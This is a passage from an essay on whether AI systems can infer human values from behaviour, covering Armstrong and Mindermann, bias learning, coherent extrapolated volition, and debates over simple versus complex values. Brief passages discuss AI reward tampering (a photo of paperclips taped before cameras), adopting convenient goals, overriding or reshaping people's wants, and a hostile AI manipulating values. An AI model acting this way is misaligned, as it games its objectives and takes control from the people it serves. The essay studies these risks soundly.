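$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair that fits, where $c$ is small. The fixed-routine explanation needs only the policy and a few instructions for wrapping it up as a planner, so

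$$K(\text{fixed routine}, 0) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + 2c.$$

The fixed routine is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and by the same reasoning, so are the perfect planner and the perverse one.

The friend's explanation is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is. Researchers have found that people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need thousands of such details. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit, so an explanation only a hundred bits longer starts out $2^{100}$ times less likely.

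Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, but they did not prove it. Even if the friend's explanation were the shortest of all, an explanation that assumes exactly the opposite wants would be almost as short, because it needs only a couple of extra instructions. They also considered other measures, including some that count running time, and found similar problems.

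Like any measure of description length, this one depends on the language used, as they admit. The friend's explanation, "She gave in to temptation", looks short in English because English speakers already share an idea of what temptation is and which of Leila's wants it works against. That idea contains a judgement about what counts as an error, which English speakers then apply to her behaviour.

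This matters for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Neither a preference for simple patterns nor even a complete, detailed record of behaviour separates values from errors without some prior assumption about what errors look like. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's mistakes. It is still unclear which assumptions would be enough, and whether designers can find them without settling all of ethics first.

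### Assuming a particular bias

One reply is to tell the system which mistakes people make. Psychologists know, for example, that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. A system that expects people to overrate immediate pleasures can give less weight to Leila's second slice and look for what she wants over a longer period.

A wrong assumption about human biases can be worse than none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. She works through the nights and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that assumes people overrate immediate pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing at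 night. It could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

A person's irrationality can help a system learn what she values, if the system models that irrationality correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes on the far side. A perfectly rational person stays away whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more, which shows the observer her preference.

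Some apparent irrationality comes from false beliefs. Leila might have believed that the second slice was sugar-free, in which case nothing was wrong with her wants or her self-control. An observer can try to infer such beliefs too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) discusses earlier work of this kind, including a method that estimates both what people want and how they think their actions affect the world.

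Recent work applies similar ideas to training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Noisy rationality, applied to two answers, means that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

where $r$ is how good each answer really is by that person's lights, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better one. Most systems use a single $\beta$ throughout. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower $\beta$ wherever a cognitive bias is likely to have affected the comparison.

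Suppose, for example, that one of two answers is better by one unit, and the system doesn't know which. With $\beta = 1$, a single vote for $a$ favours "$a$ is better" by $e^{1}$, or about 2.7 to 1. If the vote is suspect and $\beta$ is set to 0.1, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1, so the vote rightly counts for less.

But the formula still treats the bias as noise. If a hundred people share the bias and all vote for $a$, their votes together favour $a$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. A low $\beta$ only increases the number of votes needed to produce the error. To correct for a shared bias, the system would need to know which way the bias pushes people. Any method of adjusting $\beta$ also requires someone to decide beforehand which comparisons are suspect.

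### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so researchers would like a system to learn them. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, where some squares had rewards and others had penalties. Some of the simulated people gave in to nearby temptations, some could plan only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged their chance of slipping onto the wrong square. Shah's team trained a neural network to learn how these simulated people planned and what they wanted.

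The researchers then measured how much a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred wants, as a share of what it would earn if it knew the real ones. The results are averages over twelve kinds of simulated person.

| What the method assumed | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People are noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The real wants are known for some tasks | 89.5% |
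| People plan nearly perfectly, with biases to learn | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how well people plan | 2.6% |

So a system can learn biases it wasn't told about, but only with help at the start. In the third row of the table, it first studied 7,000 examples in which it already knew what the person wanted. In the fourth, it started with a model of a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. Without either kind of help, it learned almost nothing about what people wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

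The version that assumed nothing predicted behaviour better. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the actions of a simulated person who planned perfectly, against 63.6 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner. It had a similar lead with most of the other simulated people. Anyone choosing between the two versions by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned next to nothing about what people wanted. This is a good reason not to treat the accuracy of models like Centaur as a sign that they have found people's values.

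Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successes too. Their network could only approximate planning, and this lost more reward than learning the biases gained. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward, against about 87 per cent for the networks. The method also assumed that people have the same biases in every task, which is doubtful, since someone may be careful with money and reckless with food. In real life, nobody can give a system 7,000 cases in which they know for certain what a person wanted.

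### People who are still learning

Many bad choices come from inexperience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

They assume that she improves. Let $R^*(a)$ be how much she really enjoys option $a$, and let $a_t$ be her choice in round $t$. Her total shortfall after $T$ rounds is

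$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a_t),$$

and they require the average shortfall per round to shrink towards zero. An observer can then find her favourite with a very simple method. It guesses that her latest choice is the best one, and over time it does almost as well as she does.

But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to find out how much she likes everything else. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices don't show whether comedies were a close second or bored her. The observer needs that information whenever her wants compete with someone else's. In the tutoring case, the system has to know both that the mother would most like to pay for her son's lessons and how much she would mind giving the money away.

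The observer can learn more if the person never becomes fully consistent. Suppose she keeps choosing according to the standard noisy model, with $\beta = 1$, and watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time and comedies 30 per cent. The gap in her enjoyment between the two is then $\ln(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.7$ units. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that inferring enjoyment from such frequencies works well in the long run. The observer can infer from her slips how close the alternatives are, just as optimism revealed a preference in the example of the hole. In both cases the observer has to know what kind of mistake the person makes.

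These results are about people who eventually learn to choose well. If Leila is still learning how much cake she can comfortably eat, her choice at the tenth party is better evidence of what she wants than her choice at the first. But if she takes a second slice at every party for forty years and always regrets it, an observer who assumes that she improves would conclude that she wants the second slice.

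### Regret and second thoughts

Leila said she wished she hadn't eaten the slice. The obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that a system should listen to her, which requires it to assume that people are usually right when they look back. Without that assumption, her regret isn't evidence of her values, because her remark is part of her behaviour and every explanation of why she ate the cake already accounts for it, including one in which she made the remark because she wanted to.

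That assumption is reasonable for cake but less reliable elsewhere. A woman who leaves a violent husband may regret it during her first lonely weekend, and her friends would hope that nobody acts on the regret.

People's opinions of their own rationality also change easily. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a well-known puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Other research has found that the order of questions affects what people say they value. If a system asked Leila about the cake, her answer would depend partly on how it asked.

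A related idea is to give priority to people's wishes about their own wishes. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Mary's wish to stop wanting cake seems to reflect her values better than her craving does. But a gay teenager in a hostile town may wish he weren't attracted to other boys, and many people would say that prejudice has distorted that wish. They tell the two cases apart by relying on moral views about health, love and shame. A short rule such as "trust the wish about the other wish" gets one of the cases wrong.

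Large language models are trained on an enormous number of human opinions about regret, temptation and shame, so they can probably tell these cases apart about as well as most people. This training gives a system a rich set of normative assumptions that nobody had to write down. It also makes common opinion the standard for what counts as an error, so it offers no protection where that opinion is prejudiced, as with the wedding-night killing.

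### Inside the brain

Two people can do the same thing for different reasons, so an observer might learn more by looking at how the brain produced the action. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. If she calls his bet, the players compare cards and the winner takes the money.

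Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob, think from his manner that he has the better hand, and hope that winning a large sum will flatter him. In this situation the two aims are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to find out her aim, which her action alone doesn't reveal. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half would be trying to win money. A program that estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half would be trying to win Bob over by losing to him.

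This works only because the programmer gave the parts of the code accurate names, such as "chance of winning". The parts of the brain have no such names. A neuroscientist might find one circuit in Leila that became active when she saw the cake and another that became active when she thought about her health. The neuroscientist might label the first "temptation" and the second "what she really values", but the scan shows only that one circuit prevailed over the other at the party. In someone with an eating disorder, a doctor might reverse these labels, treating the urge to eat as the healthy want and the restraint as the illness.

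Brain evidence could still rule out some explanations of a person's behavior. If a diagram of Leila's brain circuits showed her comparing future discomfort with present pleasure, it would be hard to argue that she follows a fixed routine and wants nothing. Such evidence could therefore help a system that already had some reasonable assumptions, but it couldn't provide the initial assumptions.

The labels would also affect who makes the next decision. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person is not perfectly rational, a system that maximises her inferred reward can do better by overriding her choices. Once it has labelled Leila's second slice of cake an error, it has a reason to lock the cake away, and perhaps to change her so that she no longer wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics does not represent self-determination. If Leila would rather make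 her own mistakes than have a machine prevent them, the system has to count that preference among her values, but it could easily mistake it for another bias.

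## Whether reflection would keep or discard the detail

A system could try to correct people's mistakes by their own standards, working out what they would say if they had learned more and thought for longer. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands him box A gives him what he asked for but not the diamond he wants.

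When people say that Fred "really wants box B", they are predicting what he would choose if he knew one more fact. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolating Fred's volition. His 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a superintelligent system do this for all of humanity.

### How the extrapolation works

The system would start with a complete readout of each person's brain, or at least an approximate model of their mind, along with everything else it knew about the world. It would then give the modelled people facts they lack, as with Fred, and more time and ability to think. It would also make them "more the people we wished we were" by strengthening the traits they want and weakening those they do not. It would let them influence one another as well, because people do not develop their values in isolation.

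The output is whatever the extrapolated people agree on. How strong and settled a preference is matters as well as how many people hold it, so a vague preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and settled one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky lists three things that should make the system less confident. Spread means the extrapolation could go many ways. Muddle means a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

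He wanted the system to require more agreement before steering people towards something than before warning them off it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons we can't follow. That may be a better reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist than to fill everyone's life with cheesecake today.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this before he finished writing. He decided that rules for compromise might be too hard to remove later, and that the process should avoid such "one-way steps". Its main purpose was to find out what procedure people would want instead, so it might end up replacing itself.

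Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would reveal moral errors nobody has noticed. He suggested that later generations might be as horrified by keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school as we are by slavery, which once seemed normal. The proposal doesn't assume that values will stay complex. If some moral argument would convince anyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated people would accept it. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that a single unifying theory existed, but by 2009 he left the question open.

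### Constructing and estimating

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky said that this kind of extrapolation was "a constructor" and not an estimator. An estimator aims at a quantity that already exists, as a pollster does when averaging many answers to find the true level of support for a law. A constructor builds its result by applying operations to a starting point. If $M$ is the model of Fred, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are operations such as "add the facts he lacks" and "let him think for longer", the result is

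$$V = T_2(T_1(M)).$$

If Fred's volition is defined as the output of this extrapolation procedure, there is no separate true value that the output could get wrong, so there are no errors to average out. The oddities in Fred's psychology are then part of the input, and a system that removed them because they didn't fit a simple pattern would be extrapolating the volition of someone other than Fred.

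This answers Hanson only in part. The system would have to estimate both the state of Fred's brain and the outcome of a very long period of thought. When its measurements were noisy, it should use a simpler model of Fred to avoid fitting the noise. And if there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what Fred would conclude, his reflection is only a way of finding it, and may be an unreliable one.

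### Five intuitions about giving things back

There are two ways to correct a set of moral intuitions. One is smoothing, which means finding a simple pattern and dropping whatever departs from it. The other is to examine each judgement and ask how it arose. The table shows both methods applied to five invented intuitions. The fourth is a prejudice, and the fifth, a version of an example from Plato, is an unusual but sound exception.

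| Intuition | Smoothing | Judging how it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Return a neighbour's ladder when she asks for it | Keep | Keep |
| Repay a friend who lent you money | Keep | Keep |
| Give a dropped wallet back to its owner | Keep | Keep |
| Don't bother to repay a loan from an immigrant | Drop | Drop |
| Don't return an axe to a man who wants to kill his brother with it | Drop | Keep |

The simple pattern is "give people back what belongs to them". It fits three of the five, and a rule with both exceptions fits them all. If each intuition has an independent 30 per cent chance of being wrong, the evidence favours the longer rule by

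$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 5.4$$

to 1. If the short rule seemed twenty times as plausible to begin with, it remains the better bet, and both exceptions go.

Collecting more intuitions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the prejudice from the sound exception. A rule with only the exception for immigrants and a rule with only the exception for the axe each fit four of the five intuitions, so with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ both have a likelihood of $(1-\varepsilon)^4\varepsilon$. With enough data, smoothing would keep both exceptions instead of dropping both. To keep only one, it would need a prior that favors that exception.

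Yudkowsky gives an example of the other method. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. The system looks at the history of Fred's mind and finds that he decided out of hatred and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. When the system reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the modelled Fred is horrified by the plan. The system therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

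The same test separates the last two intuitions in the table. Perhaps people think they needn't repay immigrants because someone told them that immigrants cheat. If the system corrects that belief in its model, the intuition may disappear. The intuition about the axe depends on a true belief about what the man will do, and it would probably get stronger if people knew more about him. But the system can run this test only if its record includes more than the five verdicts. It also needs either why people made each judgement or a model good enough to show what would change it.

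Hanson can fairly reply that his principle about satisfying wants handles all five cases. The immigrant wants her money back as much as anyone, and the brother's wish to stay alive outweighs the other man's wish for his axe. So smoothing can preserve a sound exception if it finds a better pattern. But the same principle would have trouble with Powers's doctor, who could save five people by killing one healthy patient. A system that had smoothed away the refusal to kill that patient would kill him, which would be a mistake if the refusal is another sound exception.

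Judging intuitions one at a time has its own weakness, because someone can give almost any judgement an unflattering history, such as that people refuse to return the axe only because they are squeamish about blood. Changing the model and seeing what happens is more reliable than such stories, but it won't always settle the matter. Some people, like the racist Roko imagined, would still refuse to repay immigrants after learning that the immigrants are honest, and the system would then need another standard to call their view an error.

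### The errors an AI would avoid

Yudkowsky defended the detailed model partly by arguing that an AI is "not subject to most of the 'error'" under discussion. This is plausible for errors in applying a principle, because a machine does not get tired and has no relatives to favour. If it reasons well, it may also avoid the rationalisations that Yudkowsky expected from people who adopt a few simple commandments.

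The system would still inherit mistakes in its evidence. It might be immune to the framing effects that worried Hanson and still learn from a million answers that people gave under one misleading frame. It can detect this and perhaps correct for it if the record includes the wording of the questions, but probably not if the record contains only a summary of the answers.

It may also inherit bad standards for recognising mistakes. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Everyone has taught Huck that this is stealing, and he believes a better boy would turn Jim in. He writes a letter giving Jim away and feels washed clean of sin, but then he thinks of Jim's kindness and tears it up. A system that made Huck more like the person he wished he were would apply his own standard correctly and have him send the letter, removing the compassion that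 rightly stopped him.

Machines can also make errors of their own. In *Machines learning values*, the philosopher Petersen (2020) describes a system that gets a reward whenever its cameras show piles of paperclips, and that could cheat by taping a photograph of paperclips in front of them. A system that is still learning its goals could also cheat by adopting goals that are easy to reach. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing" and compares it to deciding that grapes are probably sour after failing to reach them. He cites work by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showing that one standard kind of value learner would have an incentive to do this.

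Simple goals are often easier to satisfy. A system might be unsure whether people want friendship, adventure and the chance to raise their own children, or whether all of this comes down to feeling content. The second answer would make its job much easier. If it concluded that human values are simple, somebody should check that it hadn't chosen that answer because it was convenient.

### Why reflection might simplify

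An earlier paper, Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), makes the philosophical case that reflection does more than copy people's values. It begins with the difficulty of stating even a trivial goal. A machine meant to maximise paperclips has to know whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long does. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine must learn its final goal, meaning the thing it pursues for its own sake.

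Petersen argues that a machine can reason about its final goal because a vague goal can become more precise. Someone who wants to be happy, for example, may spend years finding out what happiness would be for her by making her beliefs and wishes fit together better. Petersen offers this as an answer to the objection that if a machine judged a proposed final goal by some further standard, meeting that standard would be its real final goal. He concludes that learning a final goal is "tantamount to reasoning about" it, and that ethics can enter through this reasoning.

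Reasoning of this kind removes some details. Petersen uses Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street based on an example of Parfit's. Hortense cares about pain in the normal way, except that she doesn't mind the prospect of pain on any future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent planner would give up the exception for Tuesdays.

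The mother who favours her own son has no such conflict with herself, so coherence within one person gives her no reason to change. Petersen needs a further step. Software can copy itself, split and merge, so an intelligent program might not sharply distinguish its own later goals from those of other minds connected to it, including its designers and eventually everybody. On that view, two mothers who each want the lessons for their own child are rather like Hortense and her Tuesday self, and an impartial rule would end the conflict.

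That step is doubtful, because even if a program can be hard to separate from its copies, it doesn't follow that one mother is hard to separate from another. Petersen also mentions the objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to cause as much suffering as possible. He puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and his argument doesn't cover machines whose goals are simple enough to program directly.

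Even if Petersen is right, coherent values needn't be short. His 2020 paper discusses Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Raiffa and his wife scored the choice on ten objectives, which Petersen reduces to three with imaginary scores. Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. The objectives are simple, but finding the right way to combine them may still take a lot of detail.

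Reflection might also favour general principles because they help people resist the prejudices of their time. *Future proof ethics* points out that common sense about ethics comes partly from one's peers, so people who want to be ahead of their contemporaries need something else to rely on. Seeking a systematic ethics is one of the three pillars of the approach it describes. A slaveholder who applied a principle about satisfying everyone's wants would have had to count the slaves' wants, whatever his neighbours thought.

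Moral realism could make a simple result more likely too. In a comment on Dai's 2010 post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that realism fits well with simple values, while values that depend on human nature can easily inherit its complexity. He cited a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism. Among specialists, the figures were closer, at 42.5 and 38.2 per cent. But realism doesn't guarantee simple values, since Ross was a realist who proposed a list of basic duties.

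### Complex values and simple futures

Dai instead argues in his post that complex values could produce a simple future. He imagines an alien with all the values of a normal human, plus a wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium" that outweighs all the others. While the alien has no way to do this, it behaves much like anyone else. If it passes its values to a superintelligence, nearly the whole universe becomes orgasmium.

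Humans may resemble the alien more than they think. Someone with the resources of a galaxy could easily satisfy most of our desires, since a person can enjoy only so many friends or dinners. If a few of our values have no such limit, nearly all the remaining resources will go to them.

For illustration, suppose a system has $R$ units of resources and a hundred values. The first 99 level off, and the last grows slowly but never stops:

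$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{99}\left(1-e^{-r_i}\right) + 0.001\,r_{100},$$

where $r_i$ is the amount spent on value $i$. The best plan is to spend on each of the first 99 until another unit would add less than 0.001, which happens at $r_i = \ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. Together they use about 684 units. With only 100 units to spend, the system would therefore put nothing into the last value. With a million, it would put in more than 99.9 per cent.

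Dai concludes that if human values are like this, people might get almost everything they want from a superintelligence that had only the few values that scale. They might even avoid the dangers of extrapolation by programming those values in by hand. In the example, a system with only the last value would achieve about 91 per cent of the possible total with a million units, and nearly all of it with a billion.

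He is careful to say that this works only if the values add up. Suppose instead that

$$U = \left(1-e^{-r_1}\right) r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is spent on keeping people free and $r_2$ on making more happy lives. Freedom is cheap and soon levels off, but a system that leaves it out achieves nothing at all. To find out whether values add or multiply, someone has to study the detailed values first. Dai himself was uncertain whether only a few of our values scale.

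So his argument doesn't show that reflection would discard the detail. The alien's values are as complicated as ours, and a system that kept them all would still build a very uniform universe. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolated people might also choose something simple, a small set of background rules for the world that anyone could learn, and leave individuals to run their own lives. They could have very complicated reasons for wanting such rules.

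### The order of reflection

Reflection could also produce simple principles even if they aren't better. In 2011 a LessWrong contributor, apparently Dai again, suggested an explanation for why people accept moral theories that conflict with some of their intuitions. When most of a person's related intuitions fit a pattern, he proposed, the person treats the rest as mistakes and replaces them with what the pattern implies. This works well for judging sizes. Someone who learns what area is will sensibly correct the few estimates by eye that differ from the calculation.

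In ethics, the same habit seems to lead different people to very different theories, such as utilitarianism and egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own interests. They may have started with different intuitions, or with the same ones but met the theories in a different order. If people adopt the first theory that fits their intuitions well enough, and it then changes those intuitions, later theories will fit worse.

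Suppose, for example, that someone has ten intuitions. Utilitarianism agrees with numbers 1 to 7, egoism agrees with numbers 4 to 10, and she adopts the first theory she meets that agrees with at least seven. If she meets utilitarianism first, she revises numbers 8 to 10 to match it. Egoism now agrees with only four of her intuitions, so she rejects it. If she had met egoism first, she would have rejected utilitarianism for the same reason. Either way, she ends up with a simple, consistent morality and no remaining reason to doubt it.

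The operations in Yudkowsky's proposal could have the same problem. If the system first gives Huck a better understanding of slavery, he will probably stop wishing to be the kind of boy who turns Jim in. If it first makes him more like the boy he wishes he were, it may weaken the sympathy that would have let him see what was wrong. In symbols,

$$T_2(T_1(M)) \neq T_1(T_2(M)),$$

and the system can't say which result is Huck's real volition without some reason to prefer one order.

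Participants in the 2011 discussion gave two replies. One suspected that people adopt simple theories mostly for show, because they are useful in arguments, and keep acting on their old, complicated motives. If so, a theory damages someone's values less than it seems to. Another said that if he learned he held a moral theory only because he had heard it first, he would want to drop it and return to his earlier views. A system could apply that wish to everyone it modelled, but it could restore their earlier views only if it still had a record of them.

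Someone could also exploit the order on purpose. In the comments on his 2010 post, Dai asked Yudkowsky to imagine a hostile AI that puts a story online, knowing that it will inspire Dai to adopt values that suit the AI. Yudkowsky replied that if the story misled Dai about the facts, this would be a plain mistake. If it didn't, he said, the system should consider all the people Dai might have become, and treat the change as a distortion if almost all of them would see the inspired Dai as alien. Dai asked what would happen if those possible people disagreed. Yudkowsky admitted that if moral change turned out to have no common direction, he would have to reconsider calling it progress.

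Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, takes this worry further by imagining a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. If what is good for her to value is whatever she would value after ideal reflection, someone has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

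Carlsmith looks for a neutral way to decide how a person should reflect on her values and doesn't find one. Giving her complete information won't resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake, and it would turn her into a mind so vast that she might find its wishes incomprehensible. She could use whatever method of reflection she now trusts, but she may be torn between several, or trust a bad one. Asking which method she would choose after reflecting properly is circular, because she would already need to know what proper reflection is. Her later approval wouldn't show that the method was good, since a skilled brainwasher could make her approve of the brainwashing.

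He still thinks that different ways of reflecting may reach many of the same conclusions, and that hardly any would lead him to devote his life to eating bricks. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* similarly predicts that people will come to agree on whether it is wrong to enslave others, but not on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. Disagreement about taste does little harm, because individuals can make their own choices. The mother's partiality is a harder case. People may never agree about it, but a system can't treat it as a matter of taste because it affects other people's children.

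Carlsmith thinks a person in this position has to choose, and can treat her possible future selves as advisers she is free to ignore. If he is right, a system that reflected on her behalf might be making that choice for her while claiming to have discovered the answer.

Even when moral beliefs contradict each other, reflection may not settle whether to keep the detail. In another essay, Carlsmith lists three claims that many people find plausible: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally important difference between the two cases. At least one of these must be given up. Rejecting the second leads towards a simple and very demanding principle, while rejecting the third keeps a more complicated morality in which distance or something like it matters.

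Like Zhao, Carlsmith asks why anyone who rejects moral truth should prefer the simpler answer. He also sees a danger in just following one's intuitions, because slaveholders could have said they were following theirs.

### Keeping the original record

If reflection can go wrong in these ways, the system has a strong reason to keep the detailed record even after it has found principles it likes. It can derive the principles again from the record, but it can't derive the record from the principles. With five yes-or-no intuitions, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible records. If a system accepts a rule that conflicts with at most two of them, the rule could be a summary of

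$$\binom{5}{0}+\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{2} = 1+5+10 = 16$$

different records. Someone who has only the rule "give people back what belongs to them" can't tell whether the original included the exception for the axe.

Yudkowsky similarly criticized designers who would give an AI ten commandments. He imagined human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives. Even if the commandments somehow conveyed the first ten perfectly, the AI would ignore the rest, and its designers might discover what was missing only when people started screaming. He was dismayed that none of the proposals he had seen allowed for the possibility that the designers had chosen the wrong principles.

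People also can't state everything they value. According to *Two arguments for not thinking about ethics (too much)*, explicit moral theories will always be incomplete, because some of our morality comes from parts of the mind we can't observe. A record of what people do and feel may contain some of what their theories leave out.

This argument supports only storing the detail, not acting on it. A follower of Hanson could agree to keep a complete archive and still run the system on one principle. The loss is also less final while people are still around, since the system could ask them again. It becomes permanent if the system has persuaded everyone to accept its principle, or changed them so that they no longer have the old intuitions, which a superintelligence might do quite early.

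The main objection to keeping the record is that it may continue to do harm, because it contains every prejudice along with every sound exception. If the system isn't sure that the intuition about immigrants is an error, it will presumably give that intuition some weight, and even a small weight could cost many immigrants their money over a very large number of decisions. A more detailed record also gives the system more material for rationalising a bad decision, because it will contain an intuition in favour of almost anything.

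Yudkowsky's rule that warnings should need less support than positive instructions wouldn't keep prejudices out of the system's values. Many prejudices are objections to what other people do, such as whom they marry or where they live, and the rule would give those objections extra weight.

Designers could reduce the danger by separating the archive from the values the system acts on. The system would consult the old intuitions only when checking its principles or hearing a complaint, and would need a good argument before letting any of them influence a decision. But then a sound exception that the system had wrongly set aside would have no influence until someone noticed the mistake, which could easily be too late for the man whose brother wants the axe.
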